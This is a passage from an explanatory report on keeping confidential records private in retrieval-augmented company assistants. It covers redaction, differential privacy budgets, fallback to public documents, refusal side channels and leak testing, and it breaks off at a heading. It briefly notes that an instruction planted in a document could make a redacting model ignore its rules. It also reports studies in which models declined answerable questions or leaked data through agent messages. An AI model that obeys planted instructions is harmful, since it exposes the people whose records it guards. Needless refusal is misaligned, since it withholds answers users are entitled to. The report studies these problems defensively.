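| Method | Privacy: ordinary question | Completeness: ordinary question | Privacy: hostile question |
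| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in the same prompt | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Separate model rephrases | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Separate model replaces details with placeholders | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Separating the steps helped even when nobody attacked. The single prompt broke half the rules on ordinary questions, and the best version still broke about one in six. The test detected broken rules by looking for particular words, such as "Dr. Smith", so it favours methods that rephrase and would miss an answer that identified the doctor by description.

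Similarity is an unreliable way to attach rules, for the same reason that it can't decide permission. If the system ranks "hide customers' phone numbers" too low for a passage, the number isn't masked. The manufacturer could instead tie each rule to a label, so that the rule covers every passage in a customer's file. The redacting model also reads the documents, so an instruction planted in one could make it ignore the rules. Al Masoud and colleagues assume that only trusted people can add documents.

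They also describe a failure that better redaction would not fix. Someone asks a police database, "What misdemeanor did John Doe commit?", and it answers that a man didn't pay for parking. The answer omits the name, but the search used it to find the record, so the reader can guess that the man is Doe. In the same way, if the trainee asks what discount X gets and the assistant replies "a customer gets 10%", the masking hasn't hidden X's discount. The permission check has to exclude X's file before any masking starts.

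### Making details vaguer

Hemmat, Moqadas and colleagues (2025) propose VAGUE-Gate, which rewrites passages in less specific terms. The first rewrite drops or generalises private details, and up to four further rewrites make the text vaguer. A user sets a number, ε, between 0.1 and 1, and lower values lead to more rewrites.

One test passage read: "John S., 57, T2D dx in 2020; lost 12 lbs in six months." VAGUE-Gate turned it into a man in his late fifties, diagnosed a few years ago, who lost about a dozen pounds over half a year. A colleague would still recognise him, even though few of the original words remain. VAGUE-Gate also changed "30 minutes" to "roughly half an hour", which makes a deadline less exact without hiding anything.

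The researchers wrote synthetic documents from fields such as healthcare and law. About 40% of the sentences were sensitive or confidential. Relevance scores range from 0 to 1, and a judge model rated leakage from 1 (none) to 5 (nearly everything).

| Model | Relevance: ordinary RAG | Relevance: VAGUE-Gate | Leakage: ordinary RAG | Leakage: VAGUE-Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.557 | 3.05 | 2.28 |
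| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.743 | 0.341 | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.773 | 0.469 | 2.91 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.772 | 0.233 | 2.94 | 1.59 |

The model that leaked least also gave the least relevant answers, so some of the protection may come from not answering the question. Hemmat and colleagues claim a 1.8-point fall in leakage at ε = 0.3, but their detailed results for GPT-4o-mini show a fall of less than 0.9. Changing ε also has little effect on that model's leakage, which was 2.26 at ε = 0.1 and 2.44 at ε = 1.

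They present ε as a differential privacy guarantee, but at ε = 1 their rule keeps every private fact with certainty, which differential privacy doesn't allow at any value of ε.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can change what the assistant is likely to say. Take a collection that includes X's contract, and the same collection without it. For any set of possible answers, an assistant with this guarantee must satisfy

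Pr(answer, with the contract) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer, without the contract) + δ

and the same with the two collections swapped. The small number δ is an allowance for rare failures. At ε = 1 the contract can make an answer at most about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10 about 22,000 times, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

To meet the condition, the assistant needs some randomness. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) surveys systems including DPSparseVoteRAG, which splits the retrieved documents into groups and runs the model once on each. The groups vote on the next word, and the system adds random noise before choosing a winner. X's contract is in only one group, so it can change only one vote. To save privacy budget, the system holds this vote only where the groups disagree with what the model would have written without any documents.

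Noise lowers the quality of the text. In tests by Yao and colleagues on the Enron emails, DPSparseVoteRAG had a perplexity (lower is better) of 42.17 at ε = 1, 4.22 at ε = 5 and 2.96 at ε = 10. The model scored 3.31 with no documents, so retrieval helped only at ε = 10 or more, where the formal guarantee is very weak. According to Zhang, researchers often test at ε = 10 because their methods start to be useful there, and none of the papers he surveyed justifies the value by the needs of a real deployment.

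### Repeated questions and the privacy budget

If someone asks the same question a hundred times, the random noise starts to average out and the documents' effect shows through. The guarantees weaken accordingly. After T answers, each with its own ε, the limit for all of them together is

total ε ≤ T × ε

A hundred answers at ε = 10 therefore have a combined limit of 1,000, which offers no practical protection. More careful arithmetic barely lowers the limit at such values of ε. Zhang calculates that for a hundred answers at ε = 2, the best possible general bound is 199.6 instead of 200.

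*PRIVATE-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own privacy budget. For each question, its system, MURAG, selects the documents whose similarity to the question exceeds a fixed threshold and deducts the ε for that answer from those documents' budgets only. When a document's budget runs out, the system stops retrieving it. The total ε therefore depends on how often the system may use one document, not on the number of questions.

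In the main tests, each document could serve only one question. With a total ε of 10 for 100 general-knowledge questions, the system usually did better than the same model without documents. The usual method, which adds up ε for every answer, needed a total of more than 1,000 for similar quality. A second version, MURAG-ADA, uses a little of the privacy budget to choose a suitable threshold for each question. On sets of related questions, 40.7% of the documents it selected were among the 50 most relevant, compared with 17.6% for the fixed threshold.

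These results depend on questions that need different documents. In the general-knowledge tests, the system retrieved most documents for only one or two questions out of a hundred. A company's staff ask about the same few things. Zhang works out how long a document lasts if it may serve one question and each question needs it with probability p:

probability that it is still available for question t = (1 − p)^(t − 1)

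A document needed for 1% of questions has an even chance of still being available after about seventy questions. One needed for a quarter of questions, as the staff pricing guide might be, will probably be used up after three. Allowing five uses per document makes each one last longer but multiplies the total ε by five. Wu and colleagues suggest saving earlier answers and searching those as well, which doesn't increase ε because the system has already released them.

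### Why two epsilons may not be comparable

A vendor might offer two products that both have "ε = 10" but give very different guarantees. Zhang shows that the number means little unless the vendor also states which answers the guarantee covers, what it protects and what users can see.

| System | What ε = 10 covers | Limit after 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPSparseVoteRAG | One answer | 1,000 |
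| MURAG, with one use per document | All answers together | 10 |
| DP-SynRAG | A synthetic copy of the collection, made once | 10 |

DP-SynRAG generates a synthetic copy of the documents, adding noise in the process, and answers every query from that copy. The limit on privacy loss therefore stays the same however many queries are answered, but no answer can draw on a detail missing from the copy.

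All these systems protect single documents, while X would want protection for everything the manufacturer holds on it. If the manufacturer holds twenty documents on X, the general rule multiplies ε by twenty, so a limit of 10 becomes 200. The allowance δ grows even faster. With DPSparseVoteRAG's settings at ε = 10, two documents are enough to push δ above 1, which makes the guarantee empty. The systems also define single-document protection differently. Some compare the collection with and without the document, while others replace it with another. A guarantee of the first kind at ε generally implies only a 2ε guarantee of the second kind.

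The guarantee also covers only what the system's designers assumed a user would see. Many assistants list their sources under each answer. Listing X's contract reveals that it exists, and the guarantee does not cover that disclosure at any value of ε. A company would have to switch off source lists, which staff use to check answers, or sanitise them.

Testing attacks doesn't establish how well a system protects its data either. Wu and colleagues found that a membership attack did no better than guessing against their systems at ε = 10, compared with an AUC of about 0.6 without protection. But the guarantee alone permits an AUC of 0.99995 at ε = 10. Their result is evidence only about that attack on that collection, and a stronger attack might do much better without breaking the guarantee.

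### Many records or one customer

Differential privacy works well when many documents contain the same answer. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DP-KSA, which retrieves 80 documents and has a model answer the question separately from each. It counts how many answers contain each word and looks for a clear gap between the counts of the common words and the rest. Changing one document changes one answer, which can alter the gap by at most 2. If the gap still exceeds 2 after the system adds noise, the system releases the common words, and a model writes the final answer from them and the question. Otherwise the model answers without any documents.

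Suppose the trainee asks how long the company's warranties usually last. Of 80 customers' contracts, 70 specify two years and X's specifies five. "Two years" is by far the most common answer whether or not X's contract is in the collection, so the trainee gets a useful answer and learns nothing about X. A permission filter alone would have blocked the answer, because the trainee isn't allowed to open any of the contracts.

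If the trainee asks how long X's warranty is, the right answer appears in only one contract and gets one vote, so the system discards it. A better design could not avoid this. Suppose a model that has never seen X's contract would guess the right answer, "five years", once in a hundred attempts. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, the assistant may give that answer at most 2.7 times in a hundred. At ε = 10 it may give it every time, but then the guarantee no longer protects the contract. X's account manager is entitled to the answer but would get no more from such a system than the trainee.

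The gains on suitable questions are modest so far. Tang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets, using Wikipedia in place of private documents. With Llama 3.2 (3B), the F1 score on one set rose from 21.67 without retrieval to 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, retrieval generally gave no benefit on that set. Wikipedia often repeats a fact across several articles, which helps the vote, but a company's files may repeat facts less often.

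The manufacturer could therefore reserve differential privacy for questions about customers in general and allow a fixed number of them per month. For a question about X, it would check permission, retrieve X's file, and replace the names that the answer doesn't need with consistent pseudonyms before sending the passage to the model.

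## Falling back to public documents

When a query needs the confidential store but the assistant can't use it, a fallback-to-public policy has the assistant answer from public documents alone. This keeps the assistant working, but the manufacturer's manuals rarely contain what X's file would have provided. For example, if someone asks "What warranty did we agree with X?", the public manual gives two years for every pump, although X negotiated five.

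### What triggers a fallback

Four events can trigger it:

- The user has no permission. The trainee asks the question, and the search excludes X's file.
- The router is uncertain. X's account manager asks how long "the Leeds pumps" are covered, and the router's estimate that the query needs confidential data falls below its threshold.
- The permission service fails. The assistant can't confirm anyone's rights, so it has to treat everyone as having none.
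- The search finds no permitted passage. Perhaps nobody indexed the contract, or the account manager's group membership has lapsed.

The trainee isn't entitled to the answer but the account manager is, so the two cases need different fixes. *Beyond Document Retrieval* therefore treats denied access, an unavailable source and insufficient context as separate outcomes instead of silent search failures. In its comparison of two assistants, the one that queried the database without checks gave eight confidently wrong answers, and the one with explicit checks and outcomes gave none. On the questions both answered, each was right 90% of the time, so the second assistant did better because of which questions it declined to answer.

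A fallback can also expose the query if an outside company hosts the manuals. While the permission service is down, every confidential query would go to that company, so the assistant should remove customers' names first or search an in-house copy.

### Four ways to reply

| Form | Reply to "What warranty did we agree with X?" | Result for X's account manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent public answer | "The warranty is two years." | May quote the wrong term to X |
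| Public answer that states its limits | "The standard warranty is two years. I searched only public documents, so this leaves out any terms agreed with a customer." | Knows to check the contract |
| Refusal | "I can't answer that from the documents available to you." | Has no answer, but isn't misled |
| Request for approval | "This may need customer files. Do you want to request access?" | Gets the right answer later, if someone approves |

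An answer that doesn't state its limits is also dangerous for the trainee, who may repeat it to X on the phone. The software that ran the searches should add the statement of limits, because a language model may leave it out. Requesting approval makes sense for a user whose access has lapsed, but not while the permission service is down, because the assistant couldn't check the new permission either. If the router is merely uncertain, the assistant can ask the user whether the question concerns a particular customer.

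### What fallback costs

Let p be the share of queries that need confidential evidence, and f the share of those that fall back. Let a₁ be the accuracy on such queries with the evidence, and a₂ the accuracy without it. Then

fall in overall accuracy = p × f × (a₁ − a₂)

Suppose 30% of queries need confidential evidence and a quarter of those fall back to public documents. If accuracy on queries that need confidential evidence is 80% with it and 20% without it, falling back lowers overall accuracy by 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

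The loss is concentrated in 75 of every 1,000 queries, where accuracy drops by 60 points, even though that average looks tolerable. If the cause is one team's lapsed group membership, accuracy drops by 60 points on all of that team's confidential queries, and other users are unaffected.

The formula should count only queries from users entitled to the evidence. The trainee was not entitled to see X's terms, and counting queries like the trainee's would make a working permission check look like a fault.

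Accuracy also scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Of the 75 silent answers, 15 are right and 60 are wrong. If the assistant refused all 75 queries, overall accuracy would fall by 6 points instead of 4.5, so a company that looks only at accuracy would choose the silent answers. The company could correct for this by scoring a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −c. The silent answers would then score 15 − 60c in total, which is negative if c is more than 0.25. It surely is, because quoting a customer the wrong warranty does more than a quarter as much harm as quoting the right one does good.

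### Measurements of public-only answers

No published study appears to have measured fallback triggered by a refused permission. Two experiments come fairly close.

Arora and colleagues also ran ConcurrentQA with Wikipedia alone, to check whether their models had already seen the Enron emails in training. The system answered 27.6% of questions exactly right, compared with 45.0% when it could search both stores. It got 72.0% right when a question needed two Wikipedia passages and 3.3% when it needed two emails. The two kinds of question that needed one of each averaged about 18%, assuming all four kinds were equally common. The system always output a phrase, so it gave wrong answers to the questions it missed instead of refusing.

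Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Early*, tested an assistant at Salesforce that writes briefings for sales meetings. They ran it for ten customers, first with public web search alone and then with internal records and messages added. With GPT-4.1, the share of answers rated highly actionable rose from 71.94% to 82.09%. Readability hardly changed (3.69 and 3.70), so a reader couldn't have told from the writing that the internal evidence was missing. The tests involved no permission checks. Much of a sales briefing comes from public sources such as earnings calls, so losing internal evidence probably reduces usefulness less here than it would for questions about contracts.

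The value of a₂ depends heavily on how well known the documents are. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, measured accuracy on questions for which the search had not found all the evidence. Accuracy was zero on one collection, but between 35% and 71% on collections of prominent documents, whose contents the models had learned in training. No model has learned the terms of X's contract, so 20% is a generous estimate for a question about them.

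Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because guessing gets half of them right. A question like "Does this recall notice affect units we sold to X?" could have an a₂ of 50% even though the answers would be worthless.

### Public text that looks like an answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines when a set of passages is enough to answer a question. The passages are sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in them. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because a running system has no answer key to compare it with.

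In Joren and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 difficult examples. Such a check should stop the assistant from answering "What discount did we agree with X?" from the public manuals, because they offer no plausible answer. But if the user asks how long X's warranty lasts, even a perfect check could accept the two years stated in the manual, because that is a plausible answer.

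In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested the two situations separately. Setiawan gave three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) five passages per question and told them to decline if the passages didn't contain enough information. When no passage contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of questions. Setiawan then replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and put that passage among four that contained no answer. The models answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

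Unlike the planted passages, the manual is true, but it is misleading for X in the same way. As one remedy, Setiawan asked the model the question again without documents and had it decline to answer if a confident answer from memory contradicted the first. This cut the rate from 41.6% to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. It wouldn't help with X's warranty, because the model has no memory of X's contract, and the check then accepts whatever the passages support.

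Larger and newer models also have trouble when the answer is missing. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests this using the wiki for the game Minecraft. The searchable collection stopped at March 2025, and 300 questions were about things documented later, so the answers were not in the collection or, in most cases, in the model's training data. The table gives averages over 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning.

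| Search | Admitted not knowing, on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on 700 answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Five passages, one search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches if the model wanted them | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with admitting ignorance. Further searches made models less likely to admit ignorance and hardly improved accuracy. When the public store doesn't hold the answer, rewording the query and trying again, as TechRAG does, may therefore make a model less likely to say it doesn't know, because each extra search brings in more text that resembles an answer.

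Thakur and colleagues call some of these failures premise denial. One question asked how much protection copper horse armor gives. The right answer is 4 points, but one model answered 0 because, it said, no such item existed. An assistant that has searched only the manuals could similarly tell the account manager that the company has no special agreement with X. The fallback prompt should tell the model that it has not seen the confidential documents. This may reduce such denials, but Thakur and colleagues did not test a comparable warning.

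Joren and colleagues found that retrieval had the opposite effect in older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Some of that drop is legitimate, because all the questions had answers and the search supplied some of them. But when the retrieved passages were insufficient, the models still tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined.

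A model may also become too cautious. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an assistant for research groups, reports that adding five retrieved abstracts to the prompt raised the share of questions Qwen3.6 declined from 22.6% to 74.9%. When the search missed the relevant document, the model treated the answer as unavailable, even if it might have been able to answer without the abstracts. Declining is right for a question about X's warranty, but if the router has sent an ordinary engineering question to the wrong store, the user loses a useful answer.

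### Declining below a confidence threshold

An assistant can attach a confidence score to each answer and decline if the score is too low. With the values used above, an answer that has probability t of being right is worth t − c(1 − t), and a refusal is worth 0. The assistant should therefore answer when

t > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong warranty term does four times as much harm as a right one does good, c = 4 and the threshold is 0.8.

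A risk-coverage curve shows the effect of a confidence threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is its error rate on those. A higher threshold usually lowers both. Arora and colleagues drew these curves for ConcurrentQA. They measured confidence by the system's score for its best candidate answer relative to the other candidates.

When the system had to run its public searches first, its partial-credit score fell from 53.0 to 43.0. It could get back to 53.0 by answering only the 67.8% of questions it was most confident about. The answers it withheld must have averaged about 22, since 0.678 × 53.0 + 0.322 × 22 is about 43. Most of the withheld answers were therefore poor, but not all of them.

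The restriction also made the confidence scores less useful. At the same coverage, risk was higher than without the restriction, even for questions it did not block. On questions that needed one email and one Wikipedia passage, the scores were spread more evenly across the candidates (38.4% higher entropy), so the best answer stood out less. A confidence threshold that works while the confidential store is open may therefore be wrong during a fallback, and the company should set the fallback threshold using queries that have fallen back.

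Joren and colleagues fitted a simple formula to past examples to estimate how likely an answer was to be wrong. The formula combined the model's confidence with a second model's judgement of whether the passages were sufficient. For some models and collections, this raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. Declining whenever the passages were insufficient would have withheld many correct answers, because leading models still got 35% to 62% of those questions right.

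During a fallback, the software can also use the fact that it has not searched the confidential store. If the query names a customer, or the router estimated a high probability that the query needs confidential data, the assistant can decline to answer from the manuals even when the model's confidence is high.

Training a model to decline unanswerable questions can make it decline answerable ones too. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned for this purpose. It declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Some general models also decline needlessly. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking declined 12% of questions for which it had enough evidence.

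### Letting a model decide whom to refuse

So far, the permission check has decided who may see X's file, and the model has decided only whether it can answer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* tests language models that also make the permission decision. It uses two collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD, and defines four roles with progressively fewer rights for each database. The models had to write a query if the role allowed it and otherwise reply "Access Denied".

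In the first design, one model did everything from a single prompt containing the role's rights and the question. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the role's rights. The table shows results for prompts without worked examples. "Allowed" is the share of forbidden questions the system let through, and "wrong refusals" is the share of refusals that blocked a permitted question.

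| Questions and model | One prompt: allowed | One prompt: wrong refusals | Separate checker: allowed | Separate checker: wrong refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider, GPT-4o-mini | 29.2% | 8.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| Spider, DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 8.1% | 24.1% | 13.2% | 10.2% |
| Spider, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 42.3% | 6.5% | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| BIRD, GPT-4o-mini | 23.8% | 35.1% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| BIRD, DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 6.4% | 36.4% | 5.2% | 22.7% |
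| BIRD, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 17.0% | 48.9% | 7.3% | 23.4% |

The checker improved the F1 score in every row, but F1 gives equal weight to wrongly refusing a question and allowing a forbidden one. For DeepSeek-R1 on Spider, the checker more than halved the wrong refusals but allowed more forbidden questions, so a company that mainly fears leaks would do better without it. Giving Llama worked examples in the single prompt had a more extreme effect. On Spider, only 0.4% of its refusals were wrong, but it allowed 43.2% of the forbidden questions.

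Fine-tuning helped on the dataset used for training. A version of Mistral-7B trained on Spider allowed 7.1% of forbidden Spider questions, with 6.4% wrong refusals. On BIRD, the same model allowed 19.3%, and 43.8% of its refusals were wrong. GPT-4o-mini with a checker scored an F1 of 0.90 on policies with short lists of rights and 0.69 on those with long lists.

These models are old, and newer ones might do better. But the researchers produced the correct labels with an ordinary program, and if the database ran the same check before executing each query, no forbidden query would run. The language model would then explain the refusal.

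A refusal can disclose the information it is meant to withhold. "I can't tell you about X's five-year warranty" would count as a refusal in most tests, even though it reveals that the warranty exists and how long it lasts. *Protection Is Not One Event* makes the general point that suppressing an answer is not the same as preventing disclosure, so an evaluation has to examine the system's output text as well as its permission decisions.

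### Refusals that reveal a record

Suppose the trainee asks about the warranty agreed with X, then about one agreed with Z, which is not a customer. If the assistant replies "You don't have access to that" about X and "I found nothing" about Z, the trainee learns that X has a file. A fallback can also reveal this, though less obviously. If the assistant searches the manuals only after finding and rejecting X's file, the reply about X may arrive later than the reply about Z, or be the only one with a notice about public documents.

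Websites can also reveal that something private exists by refusing access to it. GitHub, which hosts software projects, returns "404 Not Found" instead of "403 Forbidden" when someone without access requests a private project. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains that this avoids confirming that the project exists.

Keeping the two cases identical is difficult in practice. GitHub has described a fault, since fixed, in which the "not found" page set a cookie only if the private project existed. In a report to the company, eli (2018) showed that response times could also reveal whether a project existed. The GitLab bug report *Discrepancy between repository API and UI* describes a web page that returned "not found" for a project's files, while the API returned "forbidden" for the same request. An assistant might likewise send a careful reply to the chat window but a revealing error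 code to the app.

The most reliable remedy is for the assistant to compose its reply without information about whether a forbidden record exists. Filtering before ranking does this, except that hidden rows can still cause a small delay in the database. If the public store is in-house, the assistant can avoid adding its own delay by searching the public and confidential stores at the same time for every query.

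Uniform replies can be dishonest. "We have no agreement with X" would hide the file, but it is false, and an account manager whose access has lapsed might believe it. "I found nothing about this in the documents you can open, and there may be others" is true for both X and Z. It is less helpful than "Your access to X's file expired on Friday", so legitimate users lose time. GitHub advises anyone who gets "not found" for a project they know exists to check their authentication, and the assistant could add similar advice to every such reply.

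Requests for approval need the same treatment. A button that appears only when there is a file to open reveals that the file exists, and so does a message that names X's account manager as the approver. The assistant should offer the button for Z as well and send all requests to one address, although the people who handle them will then spend some of their time on requests for files that don't exist.

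Falling back to public documents is worth the trouble only when the existence of the record is confidential. If the manufacturer lists X as a customer on its website, a plain refusal reveals little, as long as it doesn't confirm a particular dispute or contract. The company could label its publicly listed customers and treat all others as secret by default. Questions about a secret customer would then get the same reply as questions about a company that has never bought a pump.

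An outage notice is safe if it appears for every query while the service is down. But if each customer's file has its own partition and only X's partition fails, a notice that appears only for questions about X would confirm that X has a file.

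## Testing for leaks and lost answer quality

The manufacturer can test most of these safeguards with a few invented customers. A tester puts these customers' files in the confidential store, asks about them under different roles, revokes one person's access partway through, and then asks follow-up questions about the assistant's replies. At each step, the tester records where the invented details appear.

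### Planting records

In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) built a test collection of 100 invented documents, including emails, medical notes and support tickets. Each contains one personal detail and one harmless unique reference, such as a ticket number. The attacker asks about the ticket, and software searches the answer for the personal detail. Since the model can't have learned an invented phone number in training, an exact match must come from the document store.

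The manufacturer might plant a fake record for a customer called Brackwell Foods, with a contract number, a contact and a discount of 13.7%. Every group of files with its own access rule needs at least one such record. Each record should also include a fact that can be paraphrased, such as a threat to change suppliers, because exact matching misses paraphrases. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a search for exact answers caught only 51.8% of the replies that human readers thought revealed something from the source.

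Before trusting a result of zero leaks, the tester should ask the same questions in a test copy with the permission filter switched off. If Brackwell's discount still doesn't appear, the questions are too weak to test the filter.

Details that the tester typed don't count as leaks. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, found that 29% to 53% of the matches in their main experiment were already in the model's input. They also excluded matches with retrieved passages, because they were studying what models remember from training. A test of retrieval should exclude only matches with the tester's own words, because its purpose is to detect text from the retrieved passages.

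### Asking under different roles

The tester then asks "What discount does Brackwell get?" as Brackwell's account manager, as another customer's account manager, as the trainee, and with no identity. Only Brackwell's account manager should receive the answer, 13.7%.

The test set needs both questions the assistant should answer and questions it should refuse, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass a test that only checks for leaks. Arceo and Narsing, for example, used 300 of each per configuration.

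*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) sketches an automated version in which a user with a finance role searches for salary data. The test passes only if the restricted personnel document is missing from the results and the log contains a denial, which shows that the system refused access rather than failed to find the document. With strict pre-filtering, however, the search never considers the forbidden document, so there may be no denial to log. In that case, testers can ask the same question under an authorised role. If the account manager gets the passage and the trainee doesn't, the trainee's result was due to permissions rather than a failed search.

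Some products let a tester examine the permission filter directly. In Azure AI Search, an administrator with a special right can repeat a query with the filter off and compare the two sets of results to see which passages it removed, including any it should have kept. This right gives access to the whole index, so the company should withdraw it after the test.

### Revoking a permission mid-test

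At 10:00, Brackwell's account manager asks about the discount and gets the answer. At 10:05, an administrator removes the manager's access, and the tester repeats the question every few minutes until the system stops returning the answer. The company needs to set a maximum delay before the test so that the tester can judge whether the system passed.

*5W1H+Which* (2026) requires more than a late answer to prove a fault. There must be evidence that both answers involved the same user, the same resource and the same version of the policy, and that no exception, such as delegated access, applied. The paper also covers a job that a user requests before losing access and the system runs afterwards. Delivering the result is a violation if the policy requires a fresh check when the job runs, but not if the policy treats approval at the time of the request as lasting.

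The tester should revoke access in several ways, because systems may handle them differently. Microsoft's SharePoint indexer, in a preview version from May 2026, picks up a change to a file's own permissions on its next successful run. It does not pick up changes inherited from a folder, library or site until an administrator requests a resync. A test that only revoked access to one file would therefore pass, even though someone removed from a folder could keep reading its files through the assistant.

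The tester should repeat the question in a new conversation and in the one already open, where the discount may still be in the assistant's memory. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems for AI agents on a related problem by storing a company policy that was no longer valid alongside its replacement. Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the old one first. In more than 40% of trials, agents using those two systems took the unsafe action that the old policy permitted. The study covered outdated facts, not users who had lost access, but it shows that a system may still retrieve a record marked as revoked.

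### Following up on replies

A curious employee might ask which food companies buy pumps, then which of them renews this spring, then what that company pays. None of these questions names Brackwell, and each follow-up depends on the previous answer. The tester should set the number of turns in advance, choose each question after reading the last answer, and score the conversation as a whole.

The test should use the same conversation history setting as the live assistant. Khaderi and colleagues held ten-turn conversations with three models that had seen the Enron emails in training. With retrieval on, the models disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many email addresses and phone numbers when the full history was kept as when it was cleared after every turn. Keeping only the previous turn had about the same effect as keeping them all. These were old models leaking training data, so these ratios can't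 be used to estimate how much more a document store would leak. But they do show that testing only single questions can miss most leaks.

### Measuring at four points

For each question, the tester records which passages the search returned, what the prompt contained, what the answer revealed, and what left the company in outgoing queries. Software can save the first two inside the assistant and capture outgoing queries at the company's network boundary. When the trainee asks about Brackwell, the pattern helps to locate the fault:

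| Retrieved | In the prompt | In the answer | In outgoing queries | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | No | No | A late filter worked, but the search program has more access than it needs |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The permission check failed, and the model happened not to mention the discount |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The check failed, and the public host received the discount |
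| No | No | Yes | No | The answer came from a cache |

A test that checked only answers would pass the first three rows. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much such a test can miss when several AI agents work together. It lists seven places where data can leak, including tool calls, logs and saved files, and measured three of them in 4,979 runs: the final answer, the agents' messages to one another and their shared memory. The final answer leaked data in 27.2% of runs, and at least one of the three did in 68.9%. In 41.7% of runs, therefore, data leaked through the messages or shared memory but not through the answer.

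When only the answers were checked, the teams of agents looked safer than single agents, whose answers leaked in 43.2% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues used a strict standard that counts passing an unnecessary detail to another agent in the same system as a leak. This standard suits a test of least privilege, but a leak in 68.9% of runs doesn't mean that an outsider saw the data in all of them. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are also old.

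Test results should also be reported separately by type of detail and by language. Li and colleagues first protected their system with a filter that looked for patterns such as phone numbers in the answer. It stopped every leak of an email address, phone number or nine-digit identifier, but English questions still extracted the name or address from 35 of the 40 documents that contained one. They then added a model that screened incoming questions. Leaks fell to zero in English, Chinese and German, but 3 of the 40 documents still leaked in Arabic and 7 in Swahili, which English-only testing would have missed. The same small model did the translating, screening and answering, so poor translation may explain the differences between languages.

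### Measuring answer quality by type of question

As with fallback, overall accuracy can hide a large loss on a few questions. Suppose a new filter has these effects on 1,000 test questions:

| Questions | Number | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 700 | 90% | 90% |
| Confidential | 200 | 80% | 70% |
| Mixed | 100 | 60% | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 85% | 80% |

Overall accuracy falls by only five points, but the assistant now fails on most questions that need both stores. To measure this loss, the company has to run its test questions with the permissions of users who are allowed to read both stores. It also needs enough questions that draw on both, because a score of 30% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about nine points.

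The choice of score also affects whether a test detects lost answer quality. *Protection Is Not One Event* tested a rule that drops passages with a cosine similarity to the question below 0.5. On Phi-4-14B, the rule added 3.6 points to a score that compares the whole reply with a short reference answer, but took 13.3 points off a score for whether the reply contained the right answer. The first score rewards shorter replies, and the replies had become about 18 tokens shorter. Qwen3-8B's first score likewise rose from 18.9 to 46.8 when the prompt asked for short answers, although its replies contained the right answer less often. The company should therefore use the same answer format before and after a change, and check whether the replies contain the needed fact.

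### What 118 papers measured

The same survey, from October 2026, examined 118 papers that propose and test a protection for RAG. Only 21 (17.8%) mainly measured whether protected content reached the user or whether someone could reconstruct it. The other 97 may have had good reason to measure something else. Of those, 47 were mainly about problems such as planted documents and false attribution, and 26 were mainly about blocking access, where counting forbidden retrievals is a sensible test. But success on those measures isn't evidence that confidential facts stay secret.

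Of the 118 papers, 108 (92%) reported that their method improved protection, nine reported mixed effects and one reported that protection got worse. This is weak evidence that the methods would protect a company, for several reasons:

- Most researchers tested their own defence against attacks they had set up themselves. The survey has some concern about the independence of 109 of the evaluations.
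- The attackers were mostly undemanding. In 51 papers the attacker asked one question, in 25 there was no questioning at all, and in 31 the questions were fixed in advance. Only 11 let the attacker adapt to the replies over several queries.
- The most popular test collections contain general knowledge, with little that is sensitive. Natural Questions appeared in 35 papers and the Enron emails in 12.
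- The survey has serious concerns about how 72 of the papers handle uncertainty, because they give single figures without error margins or statistical tests.

Researchers are also less likely to publish a defence that failed. Only three of the six papers that looked directly for personal identifiers in the answers reported a clear improvement, compared with 94% to 96% of those on access, detection and integrity, though six papers is a small sample.

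### Copying and fact recovery

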